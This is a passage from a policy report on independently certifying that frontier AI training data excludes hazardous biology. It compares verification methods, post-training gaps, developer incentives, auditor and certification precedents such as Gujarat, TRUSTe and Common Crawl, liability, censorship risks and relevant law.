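Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs a program and signs a statement of what it ran. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI chips could use this environment to report which data a training run used. This method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the certifier has to trust the chip manufacturer. The developer also physically holds the chips, and O'Gara and colleagues say that protecting them from well-funded tampering needs more research. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect purpose-built chips to take six to ten years if existing ones prove inadequate.

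Inspectors could instead visit the data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that they tap the network, have the developer commit to records of its computations, and rerun a random selection of those computations on isolated computers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that many agreements between states could be verified without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. A private steward would need a contract or a law to get the same access.

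Inspectors who rerun the training may get a different result even if the developer was honest, because AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6–8.2%. The slowdown would be much larger with some ways of splitting a larger model across chips. The inspectors also need saved copies of the model to restart from, each about 810 gigabytes for a 405-billion-parameter model.

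Inspectors could also look for a second, undeclared training run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking whether a data centre's work can be divided into separate compartments. Running finished models naturally allows this, but training a frontier model does not. The method might still miss a small fine-tuning run, which can take less than a day on one chip.

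### Why tests on the finished model are only evidence

A certifier without access to the training run can test the finished model. Models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than other text, and a membership test looks for this difference. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such tests on models whose training data is public, using documents from the training data matched with similar ones that were not in it. The best tests scored 0.68 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. Scores improved as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters but levelled off at 32 billion.

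One of the two best tests, also one of the simplest, compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far ordinary compression software can shrink it. Its score averaged only 0.59 on pretraining documents. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups of documents, scores shifted by as much as 0.42, because the tests partly measured differences between the texts.

Combining weak results from many documents works better. This method, called dataset inference, tests whether the model shows more signs of having been trained on a whole collection than on comparable unseen text. Comparable text is hard to find, and if the two collections differ in style or subject, the test can wrongly indicate that the developer used the data, as *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) explains. Comparing older documents with newer ones is especially unreliable. *Excess Separability*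 (2026) cites work in which a classifier separated the two groups well without using the model.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. To count as proof, a test needs a known false positive rate, meaning how often it would give a positive result for a model that was not trained on the data. Measuring that rate would require training the same model repeatedly without the data. This is far too expensive for a large model, and outsiders could not do it anyway because they do not know the rest of the corpus.

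Some researchers recommend planting random markers in training data. For example, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article, and a tester could later rank all 1 billion possible numbers by how predictable the model finds them. If the model had not been trained on the marked article, the chance of the real number ranking in the top 1,000 would be at most one in a million. A steward could put markers in the certified documents to show that the developer used them, and different markers in the removed documents to catch a developer that trained on those. This would work best against careless developers, because a dishonest one could search for the markers and delete them. A model may also fail to memorise a number it saw only once, so a negative result would not prove that the developer left the marked documents out.

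*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a test meant to show directly that a developer did not use a dataset. Two models that were not trained on a set of documents tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict, and training on the documents disturbs that ranking. PRISM uses a reference model known not to have been trained on the dataset, and a second version of it that is trained on the dataset while imitating the model under investigation. If the investigated model's ranking is closer to the original reference model's than to the second version's, it probably was not trained on the dataset.

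The PRISM test correctly cleared models with up to 6.9 billion parameters of training on eight datasets. With a 1-billion-parameter reference model, it did not clear a model that had trained on them. But when Shetty and colleagues used a 160-million-parameter reference model, the test wrongly cleared that same model for three of the four datasets they tried. The test also assumes that the developer used either all of a dataset or none of it. A steward could use it to support a claim that the developer did not train on a particular collection of virology papers, but not a claim that the developer used nothing outside the certified corpus.

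| Method | Cost | Largest scale shown | What the certifier must trust | Trade secrets revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | Up to 1.19 times the running time and 1.11 times the memory | 2 billion parameters | The protected recording program | Fingerprints of the data, but not the training method |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | About 1,000 times the running time for a fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters, for one fine-tuning step | The cryptography and the software | Usually the training method, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) |
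| Secure chips | Little extra computation; years of work if new chips are needed | No frontier pretraining run publicly known | The manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering | Little, if the chip does not leak |
| On-site inspection | Staff, network taps, stored copies and reruns | No full inspection publicly known; reproducible training at 7 billion parameters | The inspectors and their equipment | Potentially everything, unless reruns stay in a sealed facility |
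| Tests on the finished model | Low; mostly queries to the model | 32 billion parameters | The comparison data and statistical assumptions | Very little beyond the model's word probabilities |

For a small open model, a steward could use Training Witnesses now. For a frontier model, the most realistic choice is probably to have inspectors rerun sampled training steps on the developer's premises. The developer would need to commit to the corpus and keep the necessary records from the start.

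### Data added after the certificate

Even a perfect record of pretraining doesn't cover the other data that developers train the model on afterward. One example is OLMo 2, a fully open model that Shi and colleagues used in their tests. Its second training stage reused three sources from pretraining and added instructions, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and selected mathematics. Post-training used example conversations, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

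| Stage | Typical data | What a certificate for the pretraining corpus covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, code, books and papers | All of it, if a training record links the corpus to the model |
| Continued pretraining | Smaller, higher-quality collections | Only documents reused unchanged from the certified corpus |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers and conversations | Usually none of it |
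| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at tasks, with scores | None of it |

The later data is a small share of the total but can undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues restored their protein models' knowledge of viruses with less than 0.5% as many tokens as they used in pretraining. A certificate covering 99% of a model's training data could therefore be accurate and still provide almost no evidence of what the model has learned.

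Continued pretraining and fine-tuning mostly use fixed files, so a steward can certify them the same way as the first corpus. Each training record should begin with the previous record's exact final parameters. Liu and Sharma assume in their system that the starting model contains nothing hidden, so a clean record of fine-tuning proves little if the starting model came from an unrecorded run.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) present a zero-knowledge proof for fine-tuning. The developer commits to a list of sources, licences and quotas, then proves that its fine-tuning followed the list. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and the restrictions made the model slightly worse at predicting text. A steward could set a quota of zero for any source it had not certified.

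Reinforcement learning is harder to certify because most of its data is generated during training. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A steward could certify the tasks, scoring programs and tools in advance, and have the developer log every attempt for a later scan. If the model can search the web during training, the log should also include the pages it retrieved. However, the model would already have learned from any problematic data the scan found.

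Text written by another model can enter the training data at any stage. A steward can filter it like any other text, but the model that wrote it may have been trained on an uncertified corpus. If a model with detailed knowledge of virology writes a million biology answers, some of that knowledge will probably be in them. The text might also pass on traits that aren't visible in it, an effect called subliminal learning. The steward should ask for the training records of the model that wrote the data, although few suppliers could provide them today.

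A certificate for the first corpus should give the hash of the last saved model it covers. For Beam, that would be the model saved before the two further rounds of training and post-training, not the version Reflection released.

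## Who pays, who is liable and who can compel

A pre-training check takes a developer time and money before it has a model to sell, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never know the check protected them. Developers may therefore skip a check that is worth doing. The steward also needs someone to pay it, and it could be sued over the data it holds or the certificates it signs.

### What a developer gains and loses

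A certificate could lower a developer's legal risk, because a court might accept an outside check as evidence of reasonable care. It could also win customers who insist on one, and save the developer from paying for its own expert labels and classifiers. But the developer pays a fee, releases its model later and risks a leak of its trade secrets, and the model loses some ability in fields close to the hazard.

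The table illustrates this choice for a fictional developer with one rival of equal size. The figures are invented and show the effect on profit, in millions of dollars, compared with a market in which neither company submits to a check.

| Effect of the check | Rival also submits | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected liability (a 1% chance of a $1 billion claim instead of 2%) | +10 | +10 |
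| Sales to customers who require a certificate | +11 | +11 |
| Shared labels and classifiers | +3 | +3 |
| Steward's fee | −3 | −3 |
| Two weeks' delay | −10 | −18 |
| Weaker answers in biology | −4 | −7 |
| Trade secrets (a 1% chance of losing $300 million) | −3 | −3 |
| **Total** | **+4** | **−7** |

If both companies submit, each gains $4 million. If only one submits, the company that skips the check releases its model two weeks earlier, and that model answers biology questions better, so it takes $11 million of business from the certified company. Each company therefore does better by skipping, whatever the other does. It earns $11 million instead of $4 million if the other submits, and avoids a $7 million loss if the other skips. Both companies skip, although both would earn more if both submitted.

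In either case, submitting is $7 million worse than skipping. An expected fine of more than $7 million for skipping would change the decision. If a regulator caught one offender in five, the fine itself would have to exceed $35 million.

Halving the delay would make submitting the more profitable choice even without a fine. If its rival submits, a developer would earn $9 million by submitting and $7 million by skipping. If its rival skips, it would earn $2 million by submitting and nothing by skipping. A steward could save time by inspecting each source while the developer is still assembling the corpus, leaving only the final sample until the end.

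The result depends on the invented figures. For example, a developer with the only certificate on the market might win more of the customers who require one. But an open-weight developer would probably benefit less from submitting, because victims would struggle to identify who misused a downloaded copy, let alone win a claim against the company that released it. Without the liability saving, the developer in the table would lose $6 million by submitting, even if its rival also submitted. Voluntary checks could therefore be rarest for open-weight models, where filtering matters most.

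### What changed auditors' reports in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution must choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. A developer would probably choose and pay its certifier in the same way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They applied it to about half of the factories, chosen at random, and left the rest under the ordinary system.

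| | Ordinary system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | Very little oversight | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

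Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of factories audited under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

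Audits under the ordinary system were very inaccurate. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors usually charged less than the measurements cost to take, so some had probably not taken them.

The trial system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the trial factories, so the improvement did not come merely from using better auditors. Average emissions at the trial factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

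Gujarat already required auditors to renew their licences every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and could revoke their licences for false reports. These rules achieved little while factories chose their own auditors and nobody repeated the measurements. A steward's charter could contain similar promises of independence and fail in the same way.

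The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial does not show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. For example, repeat measurements are a weak deterrent if an auditor can still win business by being lenient. Their data suggest that paying for accuracy helped, but they did not randomize that change separately.

Repeat checks should be easier for a corpus than for a factory. A factory's pollution can change between visits, but a second inspector of a corpus can examine the same files and use their hashes to confirm that they haven't changed. Paying inspectors for accuracy would be harder, because experts may disagree about which papers are hazardous. A steward could instead pay inspectors according to how many planted test documents they find.

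Random assignment would also be less effective with few certifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but AI might have only two or three qualified stewards. A developer could get to know all of them and might offer them other work.

The trial also depended on public authority. The law required audits, and the regulator had used its powers to disconnect the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the trial. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the study submitted no audit in a given year, though some of these had closed or were disputing whether the rule applied to them. A voluntary steward could not impose an inspector, because a developer that disliked the choice could withdraw.

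### Privacy seals and the websites that wanted them

Voluntary certification can attract the companies that least deserve it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined seals that websites displayed to show they handled personal information responsibly. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, relied largely on what applicants said about themselves.

Edelman compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's programs on isolated computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman disclosed in the paper that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

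| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to fail the tests as those without it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. Edelman did not run an experiment, so the difference does not show that a seal made any website worse. A more likely explanation is that dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable.

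BBBOnLine, a rival issuer, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local business association. Its certified sites did better, but only three of the 287 failed, too few for a reliable comparison. It was also slow, issued only 631 certificates and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants. A strict steward could also end up certifying few developers if they could get an easier certificate elsewhere.

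TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of Edelman's study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. TRUSTe's claims and Edelman's findings could both be true, because they measured different things. The seal's rules did not limit how much email a site could send, and one certified site's sign-up form led to 485 messages a week. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived consumers through its seal programme.

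Customers could misread a "certified safe" badge on a corpus that had passed only a biology check. The buyers of advanced AI models are often large organisations with technical staff, so they may be harder to fool than online shoppers. But a steward would have much the same incentives as a seal issuer. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal and earned nothing from refusing one. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. A steward should therefore charge the same fee whether a corpus passes or fails, and publish how many corpora it refuses.

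### Common Crawl's donors and removal requests

Common Crawl already supplies web data to much of the AI industry, and its recent disputes show what a shared supplier might face. In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner accused it in *The Atlantic* of scraping millions of paywalled articles, lying to publishers about doing so and taking money from AI companies.

One family foundation had provided nearly all of Common Crawl's funding for 15 years. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press account of the investigation. Publishers had been asking Common Crawl to delete their articles. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights-holders, made such a request in July 2024. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer replied that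 Common Crawl had removed about half of the material.

Reisner found many of the articles still in the archive. The storage system records when each file was last changed, and no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. For more than 1,000 websites, Common Crawl's public search tool also wrongly reported that some crawls contained no pages. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

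Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, denied the accusations in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). He wrote that the crawler does not go behind paywalls and that nobody had claimed the removals were immediate or complete. The archive's file format does not allow editing after publication, so Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. Skrenta also said that donors have no control over what the organisation collects or removes.

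The file format explanation is plausible, but it confirms that the old articles were still there. It also makes the lawyer's figure hard to understand, and PPC Land reports that Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where such percentages came from. Hiding pages from the search tool while leaving them in the downloadable files made it harder for publishers to discover that the articles remained. No published evidence shows that a donor influenced how Common Crawl handled the requests.

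The two sides also describe the funding differently. Skrenta called the AI companies' donations "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) calculated that more than 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from leading AI companies, data brokers or donors closely affiliated with them, including a foundation backed by a former head of Google. These claims are not directly comparable, because the first is about a share of operating needs and the second is about a share of donations. A steward should publish the share of its income that comes from the companies it serves and state which donors it counts.

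Twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, joined the News Media Alliance's effort in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The alliance wrote that some of its members had been waiting more than two and a half years for a removal. Common Crawl now has a registry of publishers that have opted out and continues to refine it, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The registry keeps their websites out of future crawls but does not remove what is already in the archive.

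In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that Digital Content Next's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's statements about removals amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. A steward could therefore be sued for what it says about its data as well as for holding it.

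A steward that keeps data should design its archive for deletion from the start. It could encrypt each website's pages with a separate key and destroy that key when it accepts a removal request. The files would stay intact, but nobody could read those pages in them. Copies that users had already decrypted would not be affected. An outside inspector could test a sample of removals so publishers would not have to rely on the steward's own removal figures.

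### Who pays for illegal data or a wrong certificate

A curator is the most exposed to copyright claims because it copies material and supplies it to others. Publishers have begun to sue intermediaries. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software, which makes a web browser and search engine, of selling scraped news to AI companies as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists this lawsuit and one by Canadian publishers against Anthropic.

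Common Crawl passes some of this risk to its users. Its terms require them to indemnify it, which means covering its losses if someone brings a claim over their use of its data for AI. A steward that did the same would take on less risk, but developers would lose one of the main reasons to use it.

A certifier that works on the developer's machines avoids making its own copy of the data, but a court could still order it to hand over its notes. If it finds a folder of pirated books while looking for dangerous biology, for example, a copyright owner might seek the inspection records. Developers would be less willing to open their files if this were likely. The certifier could record only the hazards it was hired to find, though it should not promise to conceal evidence of crimes.

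A custodian of hazardous documents risks liability if the documents are stolen. Most of the text may be legal to hold, but victims of an attack could claim that the custodian's poor security helped the attacker. The custodian would need insurance, and perhaps a legal limit on its liability if it followed the required security rules.

Edelman suggests making issuers of wrong certificates liable for negligence in the worst cases. In their terms, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability, so mistakes cost them little. But people have had mixed success suing credit-rating agencies and auditors over similar errors. In English law, a company's auditor generally owes no duty of care to outside investors who read the accounts, and the victims of an attack are even further removed from a data certifier than those investors are from the auditor.

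The law would also need to define what counts as a mistake. The invented certificate for Example Science Text allows for up to about 5,500 hazardous documents, so finding one would not make the certificate wrong. A 95% confidence bound will also sometimes be too low by chance. Under a fair rule, negligence would depend on whether the steward drew the sample at random, measured its reviewers' errors and reported the result honestly.

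Full liability for any later harm would probably drive stewards out of business. In the earlier example, the steward earns $3 million for a check. If each check carried a 1% chance of a $1 billion claim, the expected cost would be $10 million, more than three times the fee. Capping liability at several times the fee would still punish carelessness, and a regulator could suspend a steward that repeatedly failed second inspections.

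### A shared filter as a tool of censorship

Software that filters virology papers out of training data can also filter out accounts of a massacre. *Position*, the paper on AI safety methods as tools for censors, argues that nothing in these methods guarantees that they will be used for good. It describes how Chinese developers filter out material that matches a list of politically sensitive keywords before training. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has created a "mainstream values corpus" for training models.

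Censored text can affect models whose developers never agreed to censor anything. *Position* cites evidence that Western models give censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available for training has already passed through state controls. A steward that cleaned a corpus for many developers could deliberately produce the same effect. *Position* also gives examples from democracies, such as the Trump administration's pressure on companies to change their models.

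Governments have easier ways to control AI than filtering its training data. They can ban a model, and companies can block its answers after training. But filtering before training is harder to notice, because the model has little information about an event that was filtered out, rather than refusing to discuss it.

*Position* recommends independent audits, better tests for suppressed information, public education and competition between models. It does not call for an end to safety research. For a steward, the most direct protection would be a law limiting its filters to specific technical subjects, such as methods for making biological weapons, and to images that are already illegal. Adding a subject would require a vote in the legislature. The vote would make the change public, though it would not restrain a government that controlled the legislature.

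The steward could also publish its criteria and the number of documents it removed from each source and in each language. The panel that inspects its confidential blocklist should include historians and journalists as well as biologists.

The panel should also read a random sample of the removed documents, because someone could hide political deletions among the filter's mistakes. In the earlier example of 1 billion documents, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate removed about 11 million, nearly all of them harmless. If someone used the filter to delete another 100,000 documents about a protest movement, a random sample of 1,000 removed documents would include about nine of them. The panel would probably notice nine documents about one protest movement among those removed by a biology filter. If someone deleted only 1,000 such documents, the panel would need to read about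 33,000 removed documents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of them.

Appeals against removal are hard to arrange because an author does not know that a private corpus once contained their paper, and the steward could not safely run a service that told them. The steward could instead appoint an advocate with access to the removed documents to argue for restoring harmless ones. Scientific societies could appeal against the removal of whole categories, for example if a filter removed most research on influenza vaccines.

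Several competing stewards would prevent one organisation from deciding what every model can learn. But if developers chose their own steward, they could pick a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories could with their auditors. Assigning stewards to developers at random would prevent this while keeping several stewards. All the stewards would apply the same legal minimum and publish their disagreements about anything beyond it. This would protect against a biased steward but not against a government that wrote a biased minimum.

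A certifier also threatens free expression less than a curator does, because it does not supply the same edited collection to everyone. But if failing the check prevented training, developers would probably remove anything that might fail, so a narrow definition of what fails would still matter.

### Laws and contracts that could require a check

Few existing rules apply to training data before a developer uses it. China's data standards come closest, but they do not include tests for weapons knowledge. The table compares the main sources of pressure in Europe and the United States.

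| Source of pressure | What it covers | When it applies | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | How the developer collected and filtered its data | By the time the model goes on the market | Most developers of general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act: systemic-risk duties | Large-scale risks from the model, including biological ones | During development and after release | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
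| US framework of June 2026 | The finished model | Up to 30 days before release | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| A customer's contract | Whatever the customer can negotiate | Usually after training | The developer that signs it |
| An insurance policy | Whatever the insurer makes a condition of cover | When the developer buys or renews the policy | The insured developer |

The technical documentation required by the EU AI Act is more useful to a steward than the public data summary, because it must describe how the developer cleaned and filtered its data. The AI Office can ask to see it, but the Act does not require anyone outside the company to compare the description with the corpus. Open models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

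The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must assess and reduce risks, including biological ones. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how, and lists filtering the training data as one possible safeguard. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. The paper's five priorities for improvement, such as standard reports on how much help a model gives with biology, concern the finished model and its safeguards, and none involves inspecting the training data.

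The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so it could hire a steward, but this power covers access to the model and its source code and does not clearly extend to the whole corpus. The smallest step towards an outside check before training in Europe would be for a revised Code to recommend one, because companies that have not signed the Code must show the authorities that they comply in some other way.

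These duties would probably not apply to specialised biological models. Training the largest version of Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, by a standard estimate from its parameters and training data, which is about a fifth of the threshold. A model that works only with DNA may also be too specialised to count as general-purpose. A duty aimed at hazardous biological data would need to depend on the type of data as well as the amount of computation.

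In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That is too late for a data check, because the model has already learned from the corpus by then. Reflection took almost four weeks to pretrain Beam, so a developer that had to remove documents and start again would need nearly all 30 days for pretraining alone.

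A large customer could demand a certificate sooner. A health service, for example, could announce that from 2028 it would buy only models trained on certified data, which would give developers time to arrange checks. This would add to the second row of the developer's calculation, and business worth more than $7 million would change the result. But people can download open-weight models without buying them, so a customer's demand for certificates would not stop an attacker from using an uncertified one.

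Insurers have more reason than most customers to care whether a certificate is accurate, because they pay if it is wrong. They could choose and pay the steward and recover the cost through premiums, which would remove the conflict of interest in Gujarat's ordinary system. In the 1890s, American fire insurers similarly financed the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. But an insurer would care only about losses its policy covers. A biological attack could cause far more damage than any policy would pay for, so premiums would not reflect the full risk.

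A legal duty would need effective enforcement. Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency clear responsibility and enough resources, with penalties in proportion to the violation. California's training-data law has none of these. For a pre-training check, the agency would also need to know about large training runs before they begin and have the power to delay them. Without that power, it could only punish a developer after the model existed.

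### Developers in other countries

A country can regulate foreign developers that want to sell there. The EU AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based, and most of those outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A country could enforce a pre-training check in the same way, by barring the sale of models that lack a certificate.

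Such a rule could also influence models sold elsewhere. *Position* points out that making a separate version for each country is expensive, so a company may apply the strictest country's rules everywhere. This is especially likely for pretraining, because a company can cheaply add an output filter for one market but would have to train a second model to change the data for that market. A European biology check might therefore protect people in Brazil, but a large country that demanded political filtering could impose its censorship on them in the same way.

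A government cannot use market access to compel a developer that does not want to sell there. A company or laboratory abroad could post an uncertified open-weight model online, and anyone could download it. The government could forbid domestic companies to host the model or build products with it. That would reduce ordinary use, but copies would still circulate privately. People could also use those copies to generate training data that gives other models dangerous abilities, as Hausenloy and colleagues warn.

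Controlling unreleased data would give a government more influence than banning uncertified models would. A foreign developer that wanted restricted measurements of how viruses escape antibodies would have to apply to the custodian and accept its conditions, unless a laboratory elsewhere had published similar results. For data that is already public, only an agreement among the countries where developers train large models could make the check hard to avoid.
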